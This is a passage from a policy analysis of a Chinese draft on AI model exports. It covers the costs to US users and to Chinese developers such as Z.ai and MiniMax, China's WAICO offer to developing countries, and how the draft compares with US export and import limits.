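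This is probably too high an estimate of the immediate effect, because it assumes that every open-weight model disappears, including the American ones and the Chinese ones already published, and that companies keep running tasks that have become five times as expensive. Many would drop the least useful tasks or choose a cheap closed model. Individual companies could also differ widely from the average. A company that uses only Claude would see no direct change, while Lindy's model costs could rise tenfold if it went back to its old supplier at the old prices.

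The supply of other open models matters most to companies like Harvey and Cursor, which want to adapt the weights. American developers of open models include OpenAI (GPT-OSS), Nvidia (Nemotron), Arcee and Reflection AI. GPT-OSS 120B nearly retook the lead from China but was slightly behind MiniMax M2, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Thinking Machines Lab and Meta have since released open models, but Nolan writes that these generally haven't matched Kimi K3's size or its popularity with developers. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which reports on a possible US ban on the Chinese models, describes strong American alternatives as "limited at best".

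A weaker model may be good enough for routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate tasks don't need the smartest model, and businesses can use cheaper ones for summaries, data extraction and customer service. The retailer in the example could probably run its assistant on GPT-OSS or a small closed model without its customers noticing. A restriction would hurt more where a company needs a model that is strong, cheap and adaptable, since few American models are all three.

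The larger cost might come from weaker competition. Ars Technica links US developers' price cuts over the summer to customers leaving for Chinese rivals. If new Chinese models stopped arriving, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less reason to keep cutting prices, and even companies that have never used a Chinese model would pay more than they otherwise would have. But American developers also compete with each other. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses were paying customers of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and Kharazian expects the company to put more pressure on prices. US hosts could also keep selling access to Chinese models that have already been published, which would limit what anyone could charge for work those models do well enough.

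## What restrictions would cost Chinese developers

Limits on foreign access to Chinese models could also hurt the companies that develop them. The argument is that these companies earn much of their income abroad and attract users and outside help by publishing weights, and that Chinese customers and investors couldn't make up for the loss. Z.ai and MiniMax provide the best evidence because both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have to publish accounts.

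### Sales abroad

MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| MiniMax's revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | $8.6 million | $45.7 million | 5.3-fold |
| Rest of the world | $21.9 million | $70.8 million | 3.2-fold |

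Foreign customers account for 60.8% of MiniMax's revenue, down from 71.8% a year earlier, as mainland sales are growing faster. Most of the revenue comes from services that MiniMax runs itself, such as its API and the video generator Hailuo AI. The October draft does not restrict these hosted services. If Beijing went further and cut off foreign access to them, MiniMax would risk roughly the full 60.8%.

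Even then, MiniMax's immediate financial loss would be small. The company keeps about 18 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of its services. If foreign sales are about as profitable as the rest, losing all of them would reduce gross profit by about $13 million per half-year. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out share-based pay and some accounting changes, was already $293 million. MiniMax is funded mainly by investors, so the greater danger is that they would expect less growth.

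Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) doesn't break down revenue by country. The company had earlier claimed customers in 218 countries and regions in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its former English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. That count is a poor measure of income, since a single developer is enough to add a country.

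Hosted services brought in 86.5% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026, and installations on customers' own systems brought in 13.5%. Requiring a licence for private installations abroad could therefore affect at most 13.5% of revenue and 19% of gross profit, and probably much less, because many installation customers are Chinese. A year earlier, installations made up 84.8% of revenue, so the same rule could have done Z.ai far more harm.

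### Earning money from a free model

Developers can make money from an open-weight model in several ways. The most important for Z.ai is hosted access, where customers that don't want to run the model themselves pay by the token or subscribe. Z.ai's subscription for programmers had more than 242,000 paying users by the time it published its 2025 results.

Other hosts can offer the same weights, which should push the price down towards the cost of running the model. But Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of August, while the number of tokens it handled grew more than fortyfold. Customers may value getting new models early or buying from the developer that knows them best. They may also have had few alternatives, since Z.ai described a shortage of computing power from February onwards. If that was the reason, its prices could fall once other hosts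 have enough chips.

A cloud company can earn money even when it charges little for the model. A business that builds a customer service system on Qwen also needs servers, storage and databases, all of which Alibaba sells. Alibaba can also rent chips to a customer that downloads Qwen to run its own copy.

Developers earn money from licences when a customer wants something the public version doesn't include, such as technical support or a model trained on the customer's own documents. Some developers also put conditions in their public licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name, which gives Moonshot free advertising. The 10-billion-dollar threshold in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is presumably meant to make the largest companies negotiate.

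Reputation is harder to measure, but it can help a company hire researchers and raise money. Z.ai's shares rose 12.62% on 17 June, the day it published GLM-5.2, and another 26.14% the next day, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). But on 17 June, the Chinese securities regulator's website also showed that Z.ai had moved closer to a second listing in Shanghai, as Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) reported. Investors may have been reacting to that news or to the model's quality, and might have bought the shares just as readily if GLM-5.2 had been closed.

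### Users and contributors

Z.ai says in its half-year results that wide distribution through open source is a "prerequisite" for getting feedback from real tasks. This is only partly convincing, because a bank that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers sends nothing back to Z.ai. The company learns far more from users of its hosted service. Publishing the weights helps indirectly, if programmers try the free version and later pay for the hosted one.

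Z.ai's anonymous test of GLM-5.3 Flash under the name Ox Alpha suggests that a model can also become popular without downloads. Within a week it was the most-used model on both OpenRouter and the programming tool OpenCode, and handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Users couldn't have chosen it for its open weights or Z.ai's name. But test models on OpenRouter are usually free, so the price probably explains much of the demand.

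Outside contributors are a stronger reason to publish. When an open model is popular, volunteers and chip companies adapt their software to run it faster, and researchers report its faults. Z.ai used SGLang, an open-source program that began at American universities, as the base for its own system for running GLM-5.3 Flash on Chinese chips. It could use SGLang for a closed model too, but its own engineers would have to do more of the adapting.

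*China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* (The Standard) links MiniMax's growth to demand for cheap models based on open source. MiniMax itself credits more paying users, more API calls and a new subscription plan. A company with closed models could achieve all three. The accounts don't show how many paying customers came because MiniMax published its weights.

### Reasons to close the best models

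A developer that publishes its weights has to recover what it spent on research and training, while rival hosts can run the same model and charge just above the cost of chips and electricity. Z.ai, for example, spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, about eight and a half times its gross profit.

Rivals can also adopt an open-weight model quickly. Z.ai said in its 2025 results that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had integrated GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release. That is good publicity, and some of these companies may be paying customers, but because the weights are public, they can also offer the model without paying Z.ai.

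Few companies have publicly given commercial reasons for keeping a model closed. Z.ai cited cybersecurity risk when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, and says it reserves the most sensitive cyber capabilities for verified security researchers and institutions. The delay also gave Z.ai a few weeks in which no competitor hosted the model. Alibaba hasn't confirmed that it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max to protect its API revenue.

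If developers wanted to close their best models anyway, a government ban on open releases would cost them less than the argument assumes. It could even help them by stopping Chinese rivals from giving away models of similar quality. But developers would lose the choice of whether to release a model openly. A company with the best model can charge for it, while one that has fallen behind may need an open release to get attention.

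### Customers and money in China

China's market is large enough to support several developers. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were handling more than 50 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 30 trillion a day for OpenRouter worldwide in late November 2026.

But a smaller company might struggle to replace its foreign customers with Chinese ones. Z.ai faces growing competition at home from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. Government bodies and large companies often want models on their own servers, and export controls wouldn't affect those sales. But Z.ai's revenue from such installations fell by 20.5%, and its gross margin on them dropped from 59.1% to 37.9%. Z.ai says it chose to be more selective, so the fall doesn't prove that demand is weak, but the company would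 have to rebuild a business it has been moving away from.

Investors gave both companies plenty of money in 2026. 第一财经 reported that Z.ai had raised about HK$75.5 billion since its listing and that MiniMax had announced in July that it planned to raise about HK$16 billion. However, foreigners can buy shares in Hong Kong, so this fundraising doesn't show whether Chinese capital alone would be enough.

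Z.ai hoped to raise 15 billion yuan from its planned Shanghai listing, including 12 billion for its base models. But it used almost HK$11 billion in the 50 days after its July share sale, and at that rate the Shanghai money would last about eleven weeks. The rate may have been unusually high because companies often pay for computing power in advance. Even so, Z.ai would probably struggle to maintain its present spending with one domestic share sale. Beijing has also already made it harder for some AI companies to accept US capital.

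### What share prices can show

If shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell in the week of the Reuters story of 7 July, it would be hard to tell whether investors thought restrictions would badly hurt the companies. Some early investors had promised not to sell their shares for six months, and those promises expired on 8 July for about 12 million Z.ai shares and on 9 July for more than a third of MiniMax's share capital, according to iFeng's *智谱和MiniMax大跌超8%* (2026). Heavy selling by these investors would have lowered the share prices even without any news from Beijing.

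The shares were also so volatile that even a large effect from the July reports could be hard to detect. Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026) reported that both companies lost nearly half their value in two weeks before mid-June. Z.ai then rose from HK$1,136 on 9 June to a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June. By 31 August it had fallen to HK$1,195, still more than ten times its issue price, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

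Z.ai completed a share sale worth HK$31.4 billion on 13 July, six days after the story. The buyers may have committed themselves before they knew of the talks, since buyers usually agree the price some days before such a sale closes. The sale announced on 13 September is better evidence of investors' confidence, because the July reports were well known by then. Z.ai expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion from new shares and convertible bonds (loans that the lender can exchange for shares). The new shares cost HK$714 each, 55% less than in July.

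Z.ai's shares fell by more than 10% at one point on the next trading day. 第一财经 attributed the fall to the fundraising and to calls by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development. Its article on the pressures facing the two Chinese companies doesn't mention export controls.

Share prices after the October draft are no easier to interpret. Investors had known since July that limits might come, so a rise after 16 October could mean they had feared something worse. A fall could reflect the new licences or both companies' constant need for more money.

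Sales are a more direct measure of whether the July reports scared customers away. Huxiu reported that Z.ai's annualised revenue from its hosted platform (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion at the end of August. Some foreign customers may have left, but sales to others more than made up for the loss. The August figure implies about $133 million for the month, nearly as much as Z.ai's total revenue in the first half of the year.

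That growth also explains why investors might care about a restriction that costs little today. At the end of August, Z.ai's stock market value was roughly 45 times its annualised platform revenue. Shareholders were expecting the company to become much larger, and it would have less room to grow if it were confined to China.

### A cloud group, an app company and a start-up

The companies would lose different things under stricter rules than those in the draft.

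| Company | Main source of income | If Beijing stopped open releases | If Beijing cut off hosted use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing | Qwen would attract fewer developers, but Alibaba could sell closed models through its cloud | Some foreign cloud customers would leave; most of the group's business would continue |
| ByteDance | Advertising and apps | Little change, because its main Doubao models are closed | Its foreign apps might need other companies' models |
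| Z.ai | Hosted models | It would lose a cheap way to win developers | It would lose an undisclosed but possibly large share of revenue |
| MiniMax | Hosted models and apps | Fewer developers might try its platform | It could lose about 61% of revenue |

Alibaba could absorb a loss that would threaten a start-up such as Z.ai. Its cloud business alone took in about 118 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, more than 160 times Z.ai's revenue for 2025. Alibaba can also use Qwen to sell other services, while Z.ai has little besides its models to sell.

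ByteDance would lose the least from a ban on open releases, but it has hundreds of millions of users abroad. Under the draft, ByteDance would need a licence to run a restricted Doubao model on servers near those users, though the licence would probably be automatic if it used its own cloud.

### How well the draft suits them

The draft protects most of what these companies sell abroad. It exempts hosted access, from which Z.ai and MiniMax earn most of their revenue, and makes licences for open releases nearly automatic. This is unsurprising, since officials consulted leading AI companies while writing it. Waiting a few days for a licence would also cost a developer little, because the developer could meanwhile sell hosted access to the new model without competition from other hosts.

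The draft fits less well with Z.ai's plans for foreign governments. In its 2025 results, the company described "sovereign AI" projects, in which it supplies a country with AI infrastructure of that country's own, and possible revenue-sharing deals with computing companies abroad. Both could put model weights on servers that Z.ai doesn't control, so each deal might need an ordinary licence, and a foreign government might not want to wait for Beijing's approval.

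Z.ai could avoid this by publishing the weights first. Alibaba has less need to do so because it owns data centres abroad, where it could keep its best models closed and serve nearby foreign customers under an automatic licence. Z.ai relies on other companies for computing power. The draft therefore gives start-ups another reason to publish their models.

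## China's offer of open AI to developing countries

In July 2026, while Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access, the government was promising developing countries more AI. On 16 July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) linked the two policies in its October draft by promising easier technology exports between WAICO members. A country's access to some Chinese technology could therefore depend on whether it has joined.

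### What China has promised

China's offer predates the talk of restricting foreign access to its models. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and that September China promised them ten training courses by the end of 2025. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan supports open-source communities and shared technical documents, but calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology. That wording left room for export controls well before the October draft.

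Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The organization is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's tasks include matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

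SESEC listed 37 members in August: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. The members include Indonesia, Vietnam, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, but not India, Nigeria, Egypt or Mexico. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy. The members have about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's population, including 1.4 billion in China. SESEC cites a higher Chinese estimate of nearly half the world's population.

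By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. The foreign ministry's spokesperson said China would now work to get the organization running.

Xi Jinping's specific pledges at the 2026 conference were modest. China would provide 5,000 AI training and research places for developing countries over five years, and set up cooperation centres for groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, according to Asia Times. The 5,000 places average 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight a year for each of about 130 developing countries.

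*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, an institute in Bratislava that studies Asia, includes the views of three experts. One of them, Veronika Blablová, thinks WAICO mostly combines work that China was already doing with individual countries. She adds that little is known about its funding or how it will operate.

### Weights, services and training

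When Chinese officials offer "open" AI, they may mean weights that anyone can download, hosted services cheap enough for most people, or help for countries that want to build and run their own systems. An export restriction would affect each differently.

| Offer | Example | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Free weights | A university downloads a Qwen model and trains it on a local language | Published weights exempt; automatic licence for new releases of restricted models |
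| Cheap hosted service | A shop owner uses DeepSeek's app | Outside the controls |
| Help with local capacity | Chinese engineers install and adapt a model for a government | Licence needed if they transfer restricted technology; easier treatment promised for WAICO members |

A course on using published models should not need a licence. But if Moonshot's engineers taught a foreign laboratory an unpublished training method on the restricted list, they would be transferring technology even if they handed over no files. The draft therefore affects help with local capacity more than any other part of the offer, and this is the part that Chinese diplomats stress most.

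The government also can't guarantee free weights, because the models belong to companies. It can approve a release almost automatically, but Alibaba still decides whether to publish Qwen4-Max. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warns in the CEIAS collection that open weights may leave the companies expected to carry out China's AI ambitions without enough money to continue operating. If they closed their best models to earn more, developing countries would lose the free weights even if Beijing imposed no restrictions.

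### Use in four regions

China's AI diplomacy is based on low prices and good performance, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). How much people in developing countries use Chinese models is less clear. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026. But these are worldwide totals, and download counts are a poor measure of use.

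In January 2026, Microsoft published some of the few country-level estimates of DeepSeek's share of the AI market. It put the share in 2025 at 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, and estimated that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. The share was much higher in Belarus (56%) and Cuba (49%), where US companies restrict their services. A lack of alternatives can therefore matter as much as a low price. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has invested in OpenAI, so it has an interest in drawing attention to DeepSeek's growth.

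Several projects have trained a downloaded model further, often to improve its command of local languages.

| Project | Country | Original model | On SESEC's list of WAICO members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | Uganda | Qwen | No |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | Singapore | Qwen | No |
| K2 Think | United Arab Emirates | Qwen | No |
| Sahabat-AI | Indonesia | Gemma and Llama | Yes |
| Latam-GPT | Chile, with partners across Latin America | Llama | No |

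These five projects show that a country can build on Chinese weights without belonging to WAICO, and that a member may prefer American ones, though they are not a representative sample. The Qwen models behind the first three projects have at most 32 billion parameters, less than a sixtieth of the draft's size limit. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up 64 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one AI chip. The draft would hardly affect such models unless they met one of its other criteria.

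A project can also start with a Chinese model and later replace it. The university in Abu Dhabi that made K2 Think built the next version on a model it had trained from scratch.

Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, said in early 2025 that it was running DeepSeek in a local data centre. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

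A country that gets free weights still needs chips, servers and networks, which Huawei supplies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that companies such as Huawei are critical to the AI systems of several countries in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America, often because they are cheaper and quicker to deploy than Western suppliers. It argues that this gives Beijing leverage, and mentions allegations that Chinese companies have installed hidden access for spying. A government that runs Qwen without Alibaba's help may still depend on Huawei for repairs and spare parts.

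### When a local copy matters

Some governments need a local copy of a model because their rules keep data in the country. Indonesia generally requires public bodies to store and process their data in the country, and Nigerian guidelines require local hosting of government data. A ministry that sent citizens' records to DeepSeek's servers in China would probably break such rules. With the model's weights, it can process the records in its own building.

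Poor connections are another reason. Frequent outages are a bigger problem than slow speeds. A clinic that is offline can't use a hosted chatbot, but a slow connection is usually good enough for typed questions, which take up only a few kilobytes each. A small model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. The clinic could download it once in about two hours at 5 megabits per second, or receive it on a memory stick, and then run it on a good laptop.

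The clinic can't use the largest models in this way. Even with the same compression, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up a terabyte and needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The models that the draft would restrict therefore matter more to a national government, a bank or an oil company than to a rural clinic. A clinic would lose more if Alibaba stopped publishing small Qwen models, but the draft gives Alibaba no reason to do that.

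### Easier exports for members

MOFCOM's spokesperson promised "more facilitation and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for cooperation on capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making, Xinhua reported. The spokesperson named a procedure for open releases, the automatic licence, but none for exports to members, so the promise might mean the same licence, a faster ordinary one, or just help with the paperwork.

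The spokesperson also didn't say what counts as a member. If signing the agreement is enough, 37 countries besides China could benefit. If ratification is also required, few or no other countries qualified when China completed its own in November. The preference seems unlikely to cover prohibited technology, since the catalogue bans its export.

According to the official explanation, the preference is meant to support the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Several facts support this explanation. The promise covers cooperation projects rather than all trade. Most WAICO members are developing countries, and WAICO says any state can join. Non-members can also still use hosted models and published weights, which probably account for nearly all use of Chinese models in developing countries today.

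Critics could instead describe the preference as a club good, which a group can share among its members and deny to everyone else. The membership list is the best evidence for this view. Russia, Brunei and Oman are members and would qualify for easier exports, while the far poorer Uganda, Malawi and Niger are not on SESEC's list. If China only wanted to help the neediest countries, it could have used a measure of income or the UN's list of least developed countries. A preference for members makes more sense if Beijing also wants to give governments a reason to join its organization.

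China could gain a good deal from a larger WAICO membership. Blablová expects the organisation to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and to open channels for selling Chinese AI. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that an institution can make China's approach seem normal by training officials and setting technical standards, without replacing existing bodies. He objects to that approach because it favours state control of information over human rights. Both wrote in August, two months before MOFCOM announced the preference, so their assessments cover only WAICO itself.

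The commentary account 玉渊谭天 calls China's control standards "non-discriminatory" and contrasts them with American rules that treat countries differently. The technical thresholds that determine what needs a licence are the same for every buyer. But its article also lists the preference for WAICO members, so the description doesn't apply to how easily a buyer can get a licence.

So far the preference doesn't seem to have attracted new members. The Next Web put the total at 38 a month after the signing, and the foreign ministry gave the same number in November, more than three weeks after MOFCOM's promise. The ministry was counting founding members, though, so it may have left out any that joined later. Governments may be waiting to learn what they would get. Some may also worry about the US reaction, since the State Department had drafted a letter discouraging partner countries from joining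 "duplicative initiatives". The draft didn't name WAICO, and the department hadn't sent it as of August.

### A ministry outside the organization

Suppose Nigeria's health ministry wants to use Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 to summarise patient records that must stay in Nigeria. Nigeria was not among the members SESEC listed, and Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install the model on the ministry's servers.

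Kenya, a member, might get the same model more easily, but only if the project counted as capacity building or technology sharing. An ordinary sale to a Kenyan ministry might not qualify. The case would be stronger if Baidu also trained Kenyan engineers to run and adapt the model, so Baidu would have a reason to include training in the contract. The training might be useful to Kenya even if the project did not qualify.

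The Nigerian ministry has several alternatives, and most of them don't depend on membership:

- It could use ERNIE 5.0 through an API without any licence, but the records would leave the country.
- Baidu could run the model in a data centre of its own in Nigeria, probably under an automatic licence. The records would stay in the country, but on a Chinese company's machines, and Baidu would hardly build a data centre for one customer.
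- A joint research project between Baidu and a Nigerian university might also get an automatic licence, if the work was really research.
- The ministry could download Kimi K3, whose published weights are exempt from the controls, and run it on its own servers.

The simplest choice is Kimi K3, or a smaller Qwen model if the ministry can't afford the hardware for K3. The ministry would have to test how well either model handles medical records and local languages, as it would with ERNIE 5.0. But it could start without waiting for officials in Beijing, and on the same terms as a ministry in Kenya.

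Nigeria could also join WAICO. Eight countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), so signing need not take long, though ratification might. Joining just to get one licence would make little sense while models as good as Kimi K3 are free to download. The preference for members would be much more useful if Chinese developers kept their best models closed, or if MOFCOM stopped granting automatic licences for open releases but still made exceptions for members.

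## The "silicon curtain" and the comparison with US controls

Some commentators see the Chinese plans as part of a "silicon curtain" between China and the United States. They use the phrase to suggest that two blocs are closing their technology to each other, as the Cold War's "iron curtain" closed the border between Soviet-controlled Europe and the West. A complete curtain would need four barriers, because each country can restrict both its sales to the other and its purchases from it.

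### Who has used the phrase

The phrase "silicon curtain" is older than the current dispute. Boehm (2021) used it in *A Silicon Curtain Descends*, published in the American magazine Reason, to describe the Trump administration's campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and warned President Biden against continuing in the same spirit. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later applied it to AI in a chapter of his book *Nexus* titled "The Silicon Curtain: Global Empire or Global Split?", which is reproduced in Zen Book Club's *Book 34*. According to Brussels Signal's *Author Harari warns Europe risks becoming a ‘data colony’*, Harari told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the US ban on chip exports had led China to develop different technology, and that a "new silicon curtain" now ran through everything from chips to the algorithms that produce news and music.

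In July 2026, days after the Reuters story, *The Silicon Curtain*, in the newsletter China AI Dispatch, used "silicon curtain" to mean a barrier that China might build. *The end of free AI?*, on the German website Xpert.Digital, used the phrase for the danger that Europe would lose access to cheap Chinese models as well as American ones.

Chinese officials use a similar phrase for American policy. On 4 December the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, talking about chips, criticised the creation of a "technological iron curtain", as Faisal (2026) reported in *Beijing Warns US Chip Curbs Are Building a 'Technological Iron Curtain'*. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so such a barrier clearly exists for chips, but that doesn't mean one exists for models.

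### American limits on exports

The US first tried to control exports of AI models with the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries could buy limited quantities, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none.

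The framework also required a licence to send the weights of closed models abroad if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. The older restrictions on selling chips to China stayed in force.

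On 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released only days before. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States" and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations newsletter. Companies that run online services usually know a customer's location and payment card but not their citizenship. Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone.

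The government's stated concern was jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that rival models had them too. Jacob Helberg, a US official, later said the purpose had been to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

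A ban on foreigners is a strange remedy for jailbreaking, since an American criminal can write the same prompts. *The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the plausible explanation that officials wanted to intervene on safety grounds and that export control, which is about foreigners, was probably the only legal tool immediately available.

The US government eased the restrictions in stages. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that after about two weeks Anthropic got limited permission to release Mythos 5 to specific recipients. CEPA, a Washington research institute, reports that the government suddenly lifted the export ban on both models after several weeks. Even so, only some trusted US organisations could use Mythos in July.

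OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also faced limits before its rollout began in the week of the Reuters story. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argued on 14 July that the United States had created a "de-facto licensing regime" for its own models, in which developers needed the government's agreement to release a strong model, although no law set out a procedure for getting it.

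On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued the newest measure, a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). The rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips that they can't import.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames the rule and stronger defences against copying at OpenAI and Anthropic for delays to Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The article came out only ten days after the rule, so the rule itself can't explain a long delay. However, developers may have lost access earlier if data centres expected the rule.

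### The distillation dispute

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce denied this in a statement, available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the US had no evidence and pointed to the very short time between the releases of American and Chinese models. It also said many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard.

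The short time between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is a reasonable argument against Moonshot having copied Fable 5 wholesale. Fable 5 was available for a few days in June and was then unavailable for weeks, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Nobody could train a model with more than 2 trillion parameters from scratch on another model's answers in that time.

But distillation can also take place near the end of training, when developers show a nearly finished model good examples to imitate. A company with many accounts could easily collect 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used for its smaller models, in about ten days at one answer a second. So the dates don't settle whether Moonshot did it.

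The double-standard argument is weaker. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, so an American company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission. The ministry named no US company that had broken a Chinese developer's terms.

By October the United States had sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, and the ministry condemned the sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

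Distillation also gives a government a reason to restrict hosted access, which the Chinese draft does not do. American developers worry about distillation more because their models are ahead. If a Chinese model took the lead, Beijing might start to worry about distillation through that model's API too.

### American limits on Chinese models

Governments restrict technology exports because they fear what foreigners will do with the technology, but they restrict imports to prevent harm at home, such as foreign technology sending data abroad or spreading propaganda. The United States has been much more active than China in proposing new limits on imported models, though so far they apply mainly to the government itself.

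Congress included two such limits in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. One covers AI from DeepSeek and its backer, the investment firm High Flyer, and also provides for covering companies on certain government lists, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The other restricts DeepSeek on national security systems, with exceptions for security work and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

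The Department of Homeland Security then extended the restrictions to 102 civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. It ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove its software and other companies' applications built on it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). No public information suggests that any of these agencies was using DeepSeek.

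The department ordered the ban in late July, long before China's export draft, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It made the order public on 19 October, three days after the draft, which made the ban look like a reply. Officials may have chosen when to publish the order with the draft in mind.

Private companies can still use DeepSeek. Axios reported in July that US officials had considered at least four ways of discouraging them in 2025:

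- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply;
- issuing an official warning about the security risks of Chinese developers;
- making US companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach;
- using powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

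Officials who feared harming innovation stopped all four. Some of them have since left, and the success of Kimi K3 revived the discussion. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. His accusation is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, but a ban could benefit them and still be justified on security grounds.

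Adding a company to the Entity List might also do less than supporters hope. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and American companies kept adopting its models. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face sends Z.ai nothing. A listing can still deter companies with cautious legal departments.

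The US government can discourage companies from using Chinese models without a formal rule. Two House committees asked Cursor and Airbnb to explain their use of Chinese models, and the State Department warned that such models promote Beijing's views and censor dissent, according to China AI Dispatch. One of Axios' sources expected this kind of pressure to work more slowly than a ban but last longer.

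On the Chinese side, the barrier to American AI services is older, and it is the most nearly complete of the four that would make up a full curtain. China's internet filters block ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Both countries helped build this barrier before Reuters reported any Chinese export plans.

### The two systems side by side

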